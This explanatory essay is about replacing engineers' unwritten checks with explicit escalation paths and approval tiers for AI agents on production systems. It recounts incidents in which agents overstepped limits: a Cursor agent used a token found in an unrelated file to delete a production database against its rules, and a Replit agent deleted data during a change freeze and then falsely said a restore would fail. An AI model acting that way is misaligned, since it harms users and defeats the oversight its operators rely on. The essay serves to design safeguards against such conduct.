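# Replacing implicit human judgement with explicit escalation paths when automated agents act on production systems

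## How people noticing problems kept production systems safe

A production system is a computer system that users depend on, such as an online shop's checkout or a hospital's appointment database. Engineers usually keep it separate from staging, a copy where they test changes before releasing them. Production systems constantly need changes, such as releasing new code, enlarging a disk, replacing an expired password or deleting unused files, and any of these can take the service down or destroy data. For decades, an engineer typed these changes by hand, or started a script and watched it run. Increasingly, an agent makes them instead. An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on its own. Today that usually means a large language model with access to tools such as a command line, though a simple script that deletes old files unattended every night also counts.

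When something breaks, monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond. An engineer who cannot fix the problem, or who lacks the authority for a drastic remedy, escalates it to someone else, such as a database specialist or a manager who may take the whole site offline. An escalation path specifies in advance what condition triggers the escalation, which named person or role has the authority to decide, and what happens if nobody answers.

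Many bad changes never trigger an alert because the person making them stops first. Suppose an engineer has a list of 200 storage volumes (virtual disks rented from a cloud provider) that look unused. One has had no traffic for months, but its name suggests tax records, so the engineer doubts that it belongs on the list. Another seems to belong to the payments team, so the engineer asks them. When a deletion fails with an unfamiliar error, the engineer stops instead of trying another way to delete the volume. After the first ten deletions, the engineer checks the traffic and error graphs before continuing. If a message arrives at six in the evening telling the engineer to delete the whole list at once and skip the checks, the engineer may well refuse.

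No rule requires these habits. Each is an implicit check, a safeguard that works only because a person happens to notice, doubt or ask. Consider a hypothetical storage-cleanup agent that is given the same list. If it proposes 200 deletions a night and picks a wrong target once in 1,000, it will pick a wrong volume about every fifth night. An engineer might have caught some of those errors, but the agent has no step for catching them unless somebody has written one.

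Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, thought that such catches play a large part in keeping complex systems running. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), he wrote that designed safety features block most failures early on, and that those that reach day-to-day operations are "mostly blocked, usually by practitioners". He gave no counts, and they would be hard to get, because nobody files an incident report when someone decides against a deletion. For the same reason, an organisation can automate a task without knowing which human checks it has removed.

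### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The database was on a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest account of what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

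The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that its login details did not match what the service expected. This is the first point where a person would probably have paused. When a password that worked last week fails today, somebody has usually changed it, and a person would naturally ask who.

Instead, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and both Crane's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unasked. An engineer might have balked at a step as drastic as wiping a disk to fix a login error. Even an engineer who was sure the disk held only test data would have had reason to check with a colleague first.

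To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, which serves as a program's password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains. A person searching unrelated files for a working token generally knows that they should mention it to someone, so this is perhaps the point where a person would have been most likely to pause.

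Using the token, the agent sent Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, a single request to delete the volume, which it specified by its identifier. The API did not require confirmation. Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane, reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in production, so a person pausing to check might also have missed the mistake. But a person would quite likely have used Railway's web dashboard, which kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, whereas the API had no such delay.

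The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer at the time, but realized what had happened only when texts began to arrive about systems going down. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later pointed out that people who see they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on. Stopping would not have helped in this case, because one call had already done all the damage.

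Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it wrote a page listing the rules it had broken. This text is poor evidence of the cause, although many headlines called it a confession. A language model answers such a question by writing something plausible based on the conversation, and the answer may not describe the computation behind the earlier call. The text does support the narrower claim that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not stop it.

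Secondary accounts differ on several facts. A news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane's post puts the deletion on the Friday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records a 30-hour outage with significant data loss, but Crane's "30+ hours" was the time between the deletion and his post. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup, and he does not say how long they had no service at all.

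Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer has "all their data" again. Railway also keeps off-site backups against disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface. Crane confirmed the recovery, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both him and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. The recovery came on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion, although Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes and his post quotes a reply. Much of that weekend was spent getting the problem to somebody who could solve it. The lasting harm was that, in the meantime, renters turned up for cars and the rental firms had no record of them, while Crane rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and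 emails.

The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick, and the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Either way, the person who made the token did not know what it could do. In its summary, the Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. It therefore misses the most alarming part of the case, which is that, by Crane's account, nobody made such a decision.

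There had been warnings. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another Railway customer lost a volume to the same API command. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee answered that the documentation described the deletion as permanent. Anthropic had published mixed evidence about the model, Opus 4.6. In more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, it was more consistently cautious than its predecessor about destructive actions, including deleting data volumes. But in tests where it operated a graphical desktop and the testers had made the task impossible, it often worked around the obstacle without asking, even when its instructions discouraged that. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had also seen the model aggressively acquire authentication tokens during internal use. The PocketOS incident was broadly similar, in that the agent met an obstacle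 and got around it without approval.

In another case, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted user Jason Lemkin's database during a freeze on all changes, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin doubted this, tried the restore anyway and got the data back. His doubt served as an implicit check, but only after the database had been deleted.

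### What automation leaves to people

The usual answer to such incidents is to put a person in charge of watching the agent. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied operators in chemical plants and on flight decks, made the classic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and so try to remove them from the system, but still leave them all the tasks the designers could not think how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, weighted towards the moments when something has gone wrong.

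Bainbridge argued that people in this position lose the skill, the knowledge and the awareness of the system's current state that they need to do those jobs. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a year only watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge also noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An on-call engineer woken by an alert has not had that time to prepare.

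Attention is the part of the argument most relevant to agents. Citing vigilance experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. If a reviewer takes three minutes over each proposal from the storage-cleanup agent, a night's 200 proposals take ten hours, and a wrong one turns up about once in fifty hours of reviewing. Judging proposals one by one is a different task from staring at a dial, so the half-hour figure does not carry over exactly, but the reviewer still has to stay attentive when problems are rare. Alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making people keep a log does not help much either, since they can write down numbers without taking them in.

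Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes a decision better or faster than a person, the person cannot check that decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concludes that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A nine-second failure is about that fast. Her last irony is that the automation that fails least often may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice.

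Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies all this to people who supervise AI agents, and adds that the loss will show late. Today's supervisors learned the work by doing it and can rely on that experience for a while, but their successors will not have learned it at all. This is an inference from industrial plants, not a measurement of software teams, but some newer evidence is consistent with it. Aquino cites a Wharton School study in which people accepted AI output with little scrutiny even when it was wrong, and another in which managers reviewed documents less carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had written them. Neither study looked at production changes, where the most important measure is how often approvers catch dangerous actions.

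### Keeping an operator active

Coda Hale, an engineer who co-founded a company selling deployment software, argued in *Risky Business Requires Active Operators* (2017) that automation removes human error but also removes human error correction. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that runs into a puppy's mess and spreads it over the whole floor.

Hale wanted people involved only at the points where the possible damage is high and no machine can verify that the change is right. He called such a point a change boundary. Releasing a new version of an application is a large risk because a subtle bug can lose money before any automatic test finds it. Starting one more server is a small risk because, if it fails to come up, the company pays for a useless machine and software can replace it automatically. An active operator, in Hale's sense, knows when they are crossing a change boundary, understands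 that this may cause an incident, and is ready to respond.

Much automation hides the boundary. Hale's example is the common practice of running database migrations (changes to the structure of a database) automatically with each new release of an application. This saves time, and nobody forgets the migration. But a badly written migration that takes milliseconds on a developer's laptop may take hours in production and lock the database until it finishes. The engineer who pressed "deploy" is thinking about the application, so they look for the fault there. Going back to the old version of the application may not help if the migration has left the database half changed. Hale's own product sent new code to a test environment automatically but required a person to press a button before it went to production.

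PocketOS fits this analysis closely. Crane distinguished staging from production in his own mind and in the layout of his systems, but the token worked in both environments, the volume had the same name in both, and the API treated deletions the same way in both. No one was an active operator when the call was made, because no one knew there was a boundary to cross. Hale was selling a product built around his argument and offered no data for it. Bainbridge's point about attention also limits the remedy, because somebody who presses a button forty times a day starts to press it by reflex, and it no longer works as a boundary. The rule seems best suited to actions that are both dangerous and fairly rare.

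### Human noticing was never reliable

Manual work on production systems had its own problems before software replaced it. In Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, John Allspaw, who worked on the systems of the online marketplace Etsy, describes how an engineer used to release new code by typing a series of commands on one server after another, which was tedious and invited mistakes. A script runs the same commands correctly on every server, every time, so engineers who automated this sort of work had good reason to be pleased.

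Human mistakes also led to some of the incidents that people now blame on agents. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Fortune (2026) traced this to a small setup mistake on his new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell real resources from duplicates. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it both plan the changes and carry them out. Whether the error was his or the agent's is debatable, and Amazon has had much the same argument in public over its Kiro coding agent. At PocketOS, too, people left a token with unrestricted access in a file, and nobody noticed until after the damage was done.

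*How Complex Systems Fail* points out that after an accident, observers judge the actions of the people involved too confidently because they know how things turned out. For the same reason, any claim that a person would have paused at some step of the PocketOS deletion is only a plausible guess. A tired engineer faced with two volumes of the same name might also have deleted the wrong one. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April shows that Railway's command was already dangerous before the PocketOS agent used it.

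Automation comes in degrees, so it is better to compare particular arrangements. Allspaw reproduces Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. Etsy had settled on different mixes of human and automated control for different jobs. For code releases and database changes, people decided what would happen and when, and software handled how it was done.

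After the PocketOS incident, Railway moved volume deletion down that scale. It announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already could. This works equally well whether the mistake comes from a careless engineer or a runaway agent, and it doesn't require anyone to hesitate beforehand, but somebody still has to notice within two days. Crane found out from his phone within minutes, but an archive that the accounts department opens once a quarter could be permanently lost before anyone looked.

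## Finding the unwritten checks before an agent takes over

Before handing a process to an agent, a team can draw up a register of implicit checks. This is a table for one process, such as deleting unused storage volumes, with a row for each check. Each row records what the person noticed, where that signal came from, what they did about it, whom they asked, and at least one date when this happened. Without dates, the register may fill up with precautions that engineers only believe they take. The team later uses the last column to record the mechanism that will replace the person's check.

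### Watching the work

The most direct way to find these checks is to sit with the engineer and watch an ordinary day's work. Incident reviews alone are one-sided because a focus on known failures overlooks the adaptations that make normal work succeed (*Performance Analysis Technique*, 2026).

Researchers in other industries routinely do this kind of watching, and it takes time. In the study plan *Engineering Resilient Community Pharmacies for Chronic Care Management*, observers visit each of six pharmacies four times, watch for 24 hours over four days and write up their notes straight after each session. They also collect written policies and memory aids staff have made for themselves. In a software team, the equivalents would be private scripts, bookmarked dashboards and a text file listing what not to touch.

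Even in 24 hours, an observer would see an engineer catch few real mistakes. At three minutes a volume, the engineer gets through 480 volumes in that time. If one in 1,000 is a wrong target, as in the storage-cleanup example, the observer has about a 38% chance of seeing even one. The observer should therefore note hesitations, such as opening a second dashboard or leaving a volume for later. Engineers also hesitate over volumes that turn out to be correct targets, so hesitations are much more common than caught mistakes.

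Experienced people often cannot explain what made them hesitate. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, a review of research methods, describes cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation techniques meant to draw out the cues and strategies behind expert performance. Researchers have used one of these techniques, the critical decision method, with firefighters. It works through particular critical incidents. For a storage team, that means asking "Which volume did you last take off the list, and what made you look twice?" rather than the more obvious "How do you check a volume?", which will probably lead people to recite the procedure.

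### Reading what people left behind

The next step is to review past incidents. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists the events after which its teams write a postmortem, a record of what went wrong and what they will change. One is a monitoring failure, "which usually implies manual incident discovery". Those postmortems are a good place to start because a person probably saw something that the alerts missed. For each one, the team should write down who noticed the problem, what they were looking at, and how long it had been going on.

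The later part of a timeline can be just as useful. Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented outage of a Shakespeare search service. Monitoring alerted an engineer within a minute, so detection didn't depend on a person noticing the problem. But 39 minutes into the outage, servers began failing again just after the team had sent them more traffic. A minute later, somebody found an order-of-magnitude error in the team's whiteboard calculation of how many extra servers it needed, and two minutes after that the incident commander reversed the traffic change. Reviewing the arithmetic after a surprise is an implicit check. The timeline does not name the person who did it, and none of the nine follow-up actions would replace it.

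The share of incidents that people find varies a lot between services. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from those built for other kinds of service. The reports came from customers as well as engineers. A team working out its own figure should separate the two, because customers will still report problems after an agent takes over, but the engineer who used to notice them while doing the work will be gone.

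Near misses are harder to find. Google's template has a heading for them, "Where we got lucky", but a team fills it in only after something has gone wrong. Abandoned changes also leave traces in cancelled tickets, withdrawn code changes and releases stopped halfway. For storage cleanup, the team can compare each old list of proposed deletions with the volumes that engineers deleted. Every volume that someone struck off may need a row in the register. At the example's error rate, 25 past lists of 200 volumes would contain about five wrong targets, many more than an observer is likely to see in a week.

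Somebody then has to ask why each volume came off the list, and the answer may be embarrassing. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016), written for Etsy, stresses the importance of talking to the people who would usually get the blame. An engineer who nearly deleted the wrong volume will keep quiet if the last person to admit a similar mistake got into trouble.

A quick search of chat archives for phrases such as "is this safe?", "does anyone still use this?" and "hold off" finds doubts people raised, along with the date, who answered and how long the answer took. The person who answered is not always the owner listed in the documentation, and the team can use these names later when it sets up escalation paths. The search misses questions asked in person and usually those sent in private messages.

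Google has automated part of this reconstruction. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how the company is introducing AI agents into site reliability engineering (SRE), its name for running production systems with software engineering methods. One of the tools, IRM-Analyzer, reads the chat messages, incident notes and typed commands from an incident. It picks out the actions people took, such as restarting a task or diverting traffic away from a group of servers, the tools they used and the explanations they considered. It then puts these in chronological order to produce what Google calls a human trajectory. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the software also suggests which steps fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion.

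Google uses the trajectories to train and grade its agents and to improve its written playbooks. For a register, the most valuable part is the list of explanations considered, since it shows what an engineer suspected and then ruled out. The white paper gives no figure for how much of a response the tool recovers. The method also starts from incidents, so it would miss cases where an engineer's doubt prevented an incident, and it cannot recover anything engineers thought but did not type.

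### Work as imagined and work as done

The last source is the difference between the written procedure and what people do. Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined" from "work as done". Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines the first as people's assumptions, stated or not, about how work should be done, and the second as what actually happens. He traces the distinction to the French ergonomists Ombredane and Faverge in 1955.

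Hollnagel argues that a procedure assumes known and stable conditions, and that the people who write it usually do so at another time and place from the work, with little feedback when it doesn't fit. He therefore objects to the traditional management view that the procedure is right and actual practice is a less effective way of doing the job. He advises against forcing practice to match the procedure, and also against rewriting the procedure to match practice, because practice keeps changing. The gap between the two is useful as information about what shapes the work. If the rule in the storage procedure is "delete volumes with no traffic for 90 days" and engineers always wait until the month's accounts are closed, they know something about those volumes that whoever wrote the procedure did not.

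An agent can look for such gaps. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) reports a 17-week trial on a team at Amazon Web Services, covering 232 incident tickets. The team kept runbooks, which are step-by-step guides to diagnosing and fixing known problems. In the second half of the trial, whenever an engineer closed a ticket, an agent compared what the engineer had done with its own first assessment, which was based largely on the runbook. It then suggested edits to the runbook to cover the difference. People reviewed the suggestions and discarded one that would have sent readers to a log file that did not exist.

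The engineers liked the system, but it did not lead them to write down more of their practice. The paper's weekly counts add up to 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets before the comparisons began and 21 changes for 155 tickets afterwards, a fall from about 0.36 to 0.14 per ticket. This drop does not show that the comparisons did harm, because the number of tickets had doubled, which left less time for documentation, and one incident can produce several tickets. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that such suggestions cannot replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. A register probably cannot replace such a policy either.

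Out-of-date documentation matters more when software reads it. In March 2026, after several outages of its online shop, Amazon wrote that one involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It added that none of the outages involved AI-written code, and that its own systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting had first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting. A colleague who had worked on that system for years might have known not to trust the wiki page. Knowing which pages are stale is an implicit check, and an agent can't make it unless the pages carry a review date or an owner.

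### The Kiro outage

An agent can also remove a check by working under an engineer's permissions. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it. According to the newspaper's four sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. A senior employee said that this outage and another involving the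 tool Amazon Q Developer were "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its published reply, Amazon rejects this account and attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It describes the event as extremely limited, with one service down in one of 39 regions and no customer inquiries, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but did not say whether that setting was on at the time. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

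The two sides disagree about blame, but both describe a role that allowed more than it should have. Amazon is right that an engineer could have misused such a role by hand, but most engineers would probably balk at deleting a live environment to fix a fault. If so, their reluctance had been an unwritten limit on how the role was used, and nothing replaced it when Kiro received the permissions. The PocketOS token also allowed far more than its purpose required.

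Some retellings obscure what happened to the second approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 AI incidents, says that Kiro "bypassed" a required two-person sign-off, and its summary of the case leaves out Amazon's reply. According to The Decoder's summary, the engineers did not need a second approval. The difference matters for a register because the team has to enforce the rule better if an agent got around it, but extend the rule if it never applied to that role.

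Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. If a colleague approves access once and the agent then works for hours, nobody is there to balk at a particular deletion. Google's white paper is stricter about credentials. It requires an agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's, and to get access only when needed, with only the permissions the task requires.

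### A register for the storage-cleanup agent

Suppose the storage team has watched its engineers work through several lists and reviewed a year of tickets and chat. The table shows five checks it might find, with illustrative thresholds.

| What the engineer did | Signal the engineer relied on | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a volume that had been idle for months | A name suggesting tax records, and the knowledge that people open these once a year | Approval gate: hold any volume whose name or label suggests tax, audit or legal data, and any volume idle for less than 13 months, until the data's owner approves |
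| Asked the payments team before deleting a volume | Memory of which team had set it up | Approval gate: send the request to the team in the ownership record; if there is no owner or no answer, keep the volume |
| Stopped when a deletion failed | An error message the engineer had never seen | Stop condition: any error not on a short list of harmless ones ends the night's run, and the agent may not try another method |
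| Looked at the graphs after ten deletions | A rise in errors or a drop in traffic on a service using the storage | Alert and stop condition: delete ten, wait 15 minutes, then pause and alert the on-call engineer if errors have risen |
| Refused an evening message to delete everything and skip the checks | Haste, an unusual request and doubt about the sender | Approval gate: no message can change the agent's limits; a named manager must approve any change to them |

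The middle column usually takes the most work, because software can read an error message or a graph but has no access to an engineer's memory of who set up a volume. Until someone fills in the ownership record, the gate in the second row will hold nearly everything or, if the team has set it up badly, nothing. The check in the first row is also weaker than the habit it replaces. A list of words will catch "tax-2024" but miss "for-margaret", which the engineer knew was the accountant's archive. The 13-month rule catches some of what the list misses, and a language model reading the names would catch more, but the model would still lack the engineer's information about who Margaret is.

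For other rows, the replacement may be better than the person. A tired engineer can skip checking the graphs after the first ten deletions, but the automatic pause happens every night. Some habits may not need a replacement. If engineers double-check a setting because of a fault in a storage system the company retired years ago, the dates in the register will show that the check has caught nothing since, and the team can drop it.

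### Knowledge that appears only when someone needs it

A register can contain only the checks that somebody has seen, recorded or remembered, so it misses knowledge that engineers have not yet had to use. In the AWS trial, a faulty internal library caused an incident that no document covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related runbook about dependency problems, which did not help much. The on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition and wrote a new runbook afterwards. Interviewing the engineer beforehand would not have produced that runbook, because the engineer had no reason to think about the library until it failed.

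Experience with old faults is easier to pass on. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how an engineer who has met a type of fault before recognises its symptoms and goes straight to the likely cause, whereas current agents start each incident without that experience. Newer systems are closing this gap. *Diviner* (2026) condenses each reviewed incident into a short summary of its symptoms, cause and remedy, which an agent can look up and use when a new fault resembles an earlier one. The people who own a service approve updates to that knowledge.

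In new situations, the agent is usually made to stop and ask. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to production alerts, hands over to a person if it cannot find the cause or if the situation falls outside its limits. Similarly, the third row of the table ends the run on any unknown error. But this only works if the agent or its software detects that something is unusual. The table will not protect the volume named "for-margaret" if it has been idle for 14 months and the ownership record lists a team that approves without looking, because the volume produces no error.

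The fallback also depends on having someone to ask. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially as agents take over low-level repairs, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. That may be reasonable for routine faults, but in the case of the faulty library, the person who found the answer came from the team that had built the service, and Bainbridge points out that people lose skills they do not use. Before automating the work, the team can at least find out whose knowledge it depends on, because the same few names will keep appearing in the column that records whom the engineers asked.

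## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

If the storage-cleanup agent had to ask before every action, the team would soon stop reading the requests. The 200 nightly deletions alone would take a reviewer ten hours, and the agent also reads traffic histories, looks up owners and checks labels. So before building any approval gates, the team sorts the agent's possible actions by how freely the agent should be allowed to take them, and four classes cover most cases.

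| Class | What happens | Storage-cleanup example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | The agent acts, and a log records it | Reading a volume's traffic history |
| Act and notify | The agent acts and tells a named person, who can undo it | Detaching an idle volume from its server but keeping the data |
| Ask first | Software holds the action until a named person approves it | Permanently deleting a volume |
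| Never | The agent's credentials do not permit the action, whoever asks for it | Deleting backups, or raising its own nightly limit |

The last row has to rest on credentials because written prohibitions did not stop the PocketOS agent.

### What puts an action in a class

The main criterion is reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo the action, how quickly and how completely. The next is blast radius, which is how much would be affected if the action went wrong. The team should also consider the effect on the cloud bill, the staff time involved and any data that could be lost, and ask whether another team or a customer could bear the loss without having agreed to the risk.

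An action can be safe by one of these criteria and risky by another. An email to every customer costs almost nothing and damages no data, but nobody can unsend it. If an agent starts a hundred large servers by mistake, somebody can shut them down, but the company still pays for the hours they ran.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, reduce the criteria to reversibility and impact, and apply the rules in a fixed order. Rules that forbid an action come first and override all others. Rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and anything left over, including actions the rule writers didn't anticipate, goes to a human reviewer. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe work, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

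Actions that are safe one at a time can be dangerous in large numbers, so an action's class should also depend on how many times the agent has taken it. An agent that may detach one volume and notify the owner should probably ask before detaching its fiftieth in one night.

Someone with authority has to settle these questions, because sensible people disagree about them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when agents check with their users. Three computer science students labelled 156 short scenarios for it according to whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79.

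### A tier table for Kubernetes

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes classes for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers. The class depends on the kind of tool and where the agent uses it.

| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Alone | Alone | Alone |
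| Propose (draft or simulate a change) | Alone | Alone | Alone, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act (make a change) | Alone | Notify | Approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

This table would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because it requires an agent to get approval before deleting a staging volume and forbids it from deleting a production volume. But the software that applies the table must check which environment a volume belongs to without relying on the agent, whose judgement would have been unreliable in the PocketOS case.

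The "propose" row allows an agent to do most of the work on a risky change without making it. For the storage-cleanup agent, however, this gives someone 200 drafts to read every night, and the table doesn't show whether reading them is worth the time.

Knowing which tool an agent will use is often not enough to decide whether it may act alone. Scaling an application from five running copies to three is routine, while scaling it to zero switches it off, and both requests use the same tool. Podala Narasimha therefore wants rules that check the details of each request, and supplies a sample rule that stops agents from deleting applications or scaling them to zero. The sample covers two kinds of application but no storage volumes, so a team that copied it would need another rule to protect those volumes. It also blocks deletions in development, which the table permits with approval. The code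 is only meant as an illustration, and the paper lists inconsistent policies as a remaining risk. The paper reports no measurements of how well the scheme works.

### The same action at a different time

A fixed table cannot capture everything, because an action's risk can change within a day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means telling the load balancer to stop sending traffic to one group of servers. This is normally a low-risk way to isolate a fault, since other servers take over the traffic. But during a regional peak those servers may have little spare capacity, and the drain could overload them.

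Google therefore assesses each action when an agent proposes it. The assessment takes into account releases in progress, active incidents, the time of day and the remaining error budget, the amount of failure a service's reliability target still allows. The result can override the agent's usual level of autonomy, which Google defines by who does each part of the work.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct a multi-step response |
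|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

L2 corresponds to "ask first", and L3 corresponds to acting alone or acting and notifying. Google's AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. Its requests go through separate control software, which can downgrade an L3 request to L2 if the risk score is high or production looks abnormal. An engineer must then approve the action before it runs.

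None of the levels bars an agent from an action entirely. Instead, Google wants its infrastructure tools to be incapable of taking down production single-handedly, whether an agent or a person calls them. This matters most at L4, where an agent may try a different remedy if its first one fails.

Whether a deletion by the storage-cleanup agent can be undone depends on the state of the system. It is easy to undo while last night's backup is good. If the backup job failed, the deletion is permanent and should move from "act and notify" to "ask first" until somebody has fixed the job. The agent should also wait during an active incident, because an engineer may need an idle volume to recover lost data.

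### What a review is worth

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) says an agent should hand over to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the limit for autonomous action. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents contact people, also uses low confidence and irreversibility, but its third condition is that the agent is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps. A team could reasonably adopt all four conditions.

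The rule is easy to program, and it errs on the side of asking. It would send all 200 permanent deletions to a reviewer every night, at $5 each, without considering whether the reviewer catches anything. An expected-cost calculation fills that gap. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the team pays c and still expects to lose p × L × (1 − r), because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is therefore the cheaper option when

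p × L × r > c

For the storage-cleanup agent, the probability that a deletion is wrong (p) is 1 in 1,000 and the loss from a wrong deletion (L) is $50,000, so the expected loss (p × L) is $50 per deletion. If each review costs $5, reviewers need to catch only 10% of wrong deletions to break even. Estimating how many errors real approvers catch requires separate evidence.

Suppose the team changes the system so that anyone can undo a deletion for seven days. A wrong deletion then costs perhaps $200, mostly for the time spent restoring the volume, and p × L falls to $0.20. Even a reviewer who caught every error would not be worth $5. The table shows what each arrangement costs per night.

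| Arrangement | Reviews | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion, no review | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Permanent deletion, reviewer catches half the errors | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Permanent deletion, reviewer catches every error | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Deletion undoable for seven days, no review | $0 | $40 | $40 |

Making the deletion reversible is better than having even a perfect reviewer check it, as long as keeping a volume for the extra week costs less than $4.80. Very large volumes might cost more.

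The $200 figure also depends on somebody noticing the mistake within seven days. Otherwise, the loss is $50,000 again. If about one in ten wrong deletions goes unnoticed for a week, the expected loss rises to $5 and a perfect reviewer breaks even. Mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in archives that people rarely open, so the team could keep those recoverable for 100 days after deletion or continue to review them individually.

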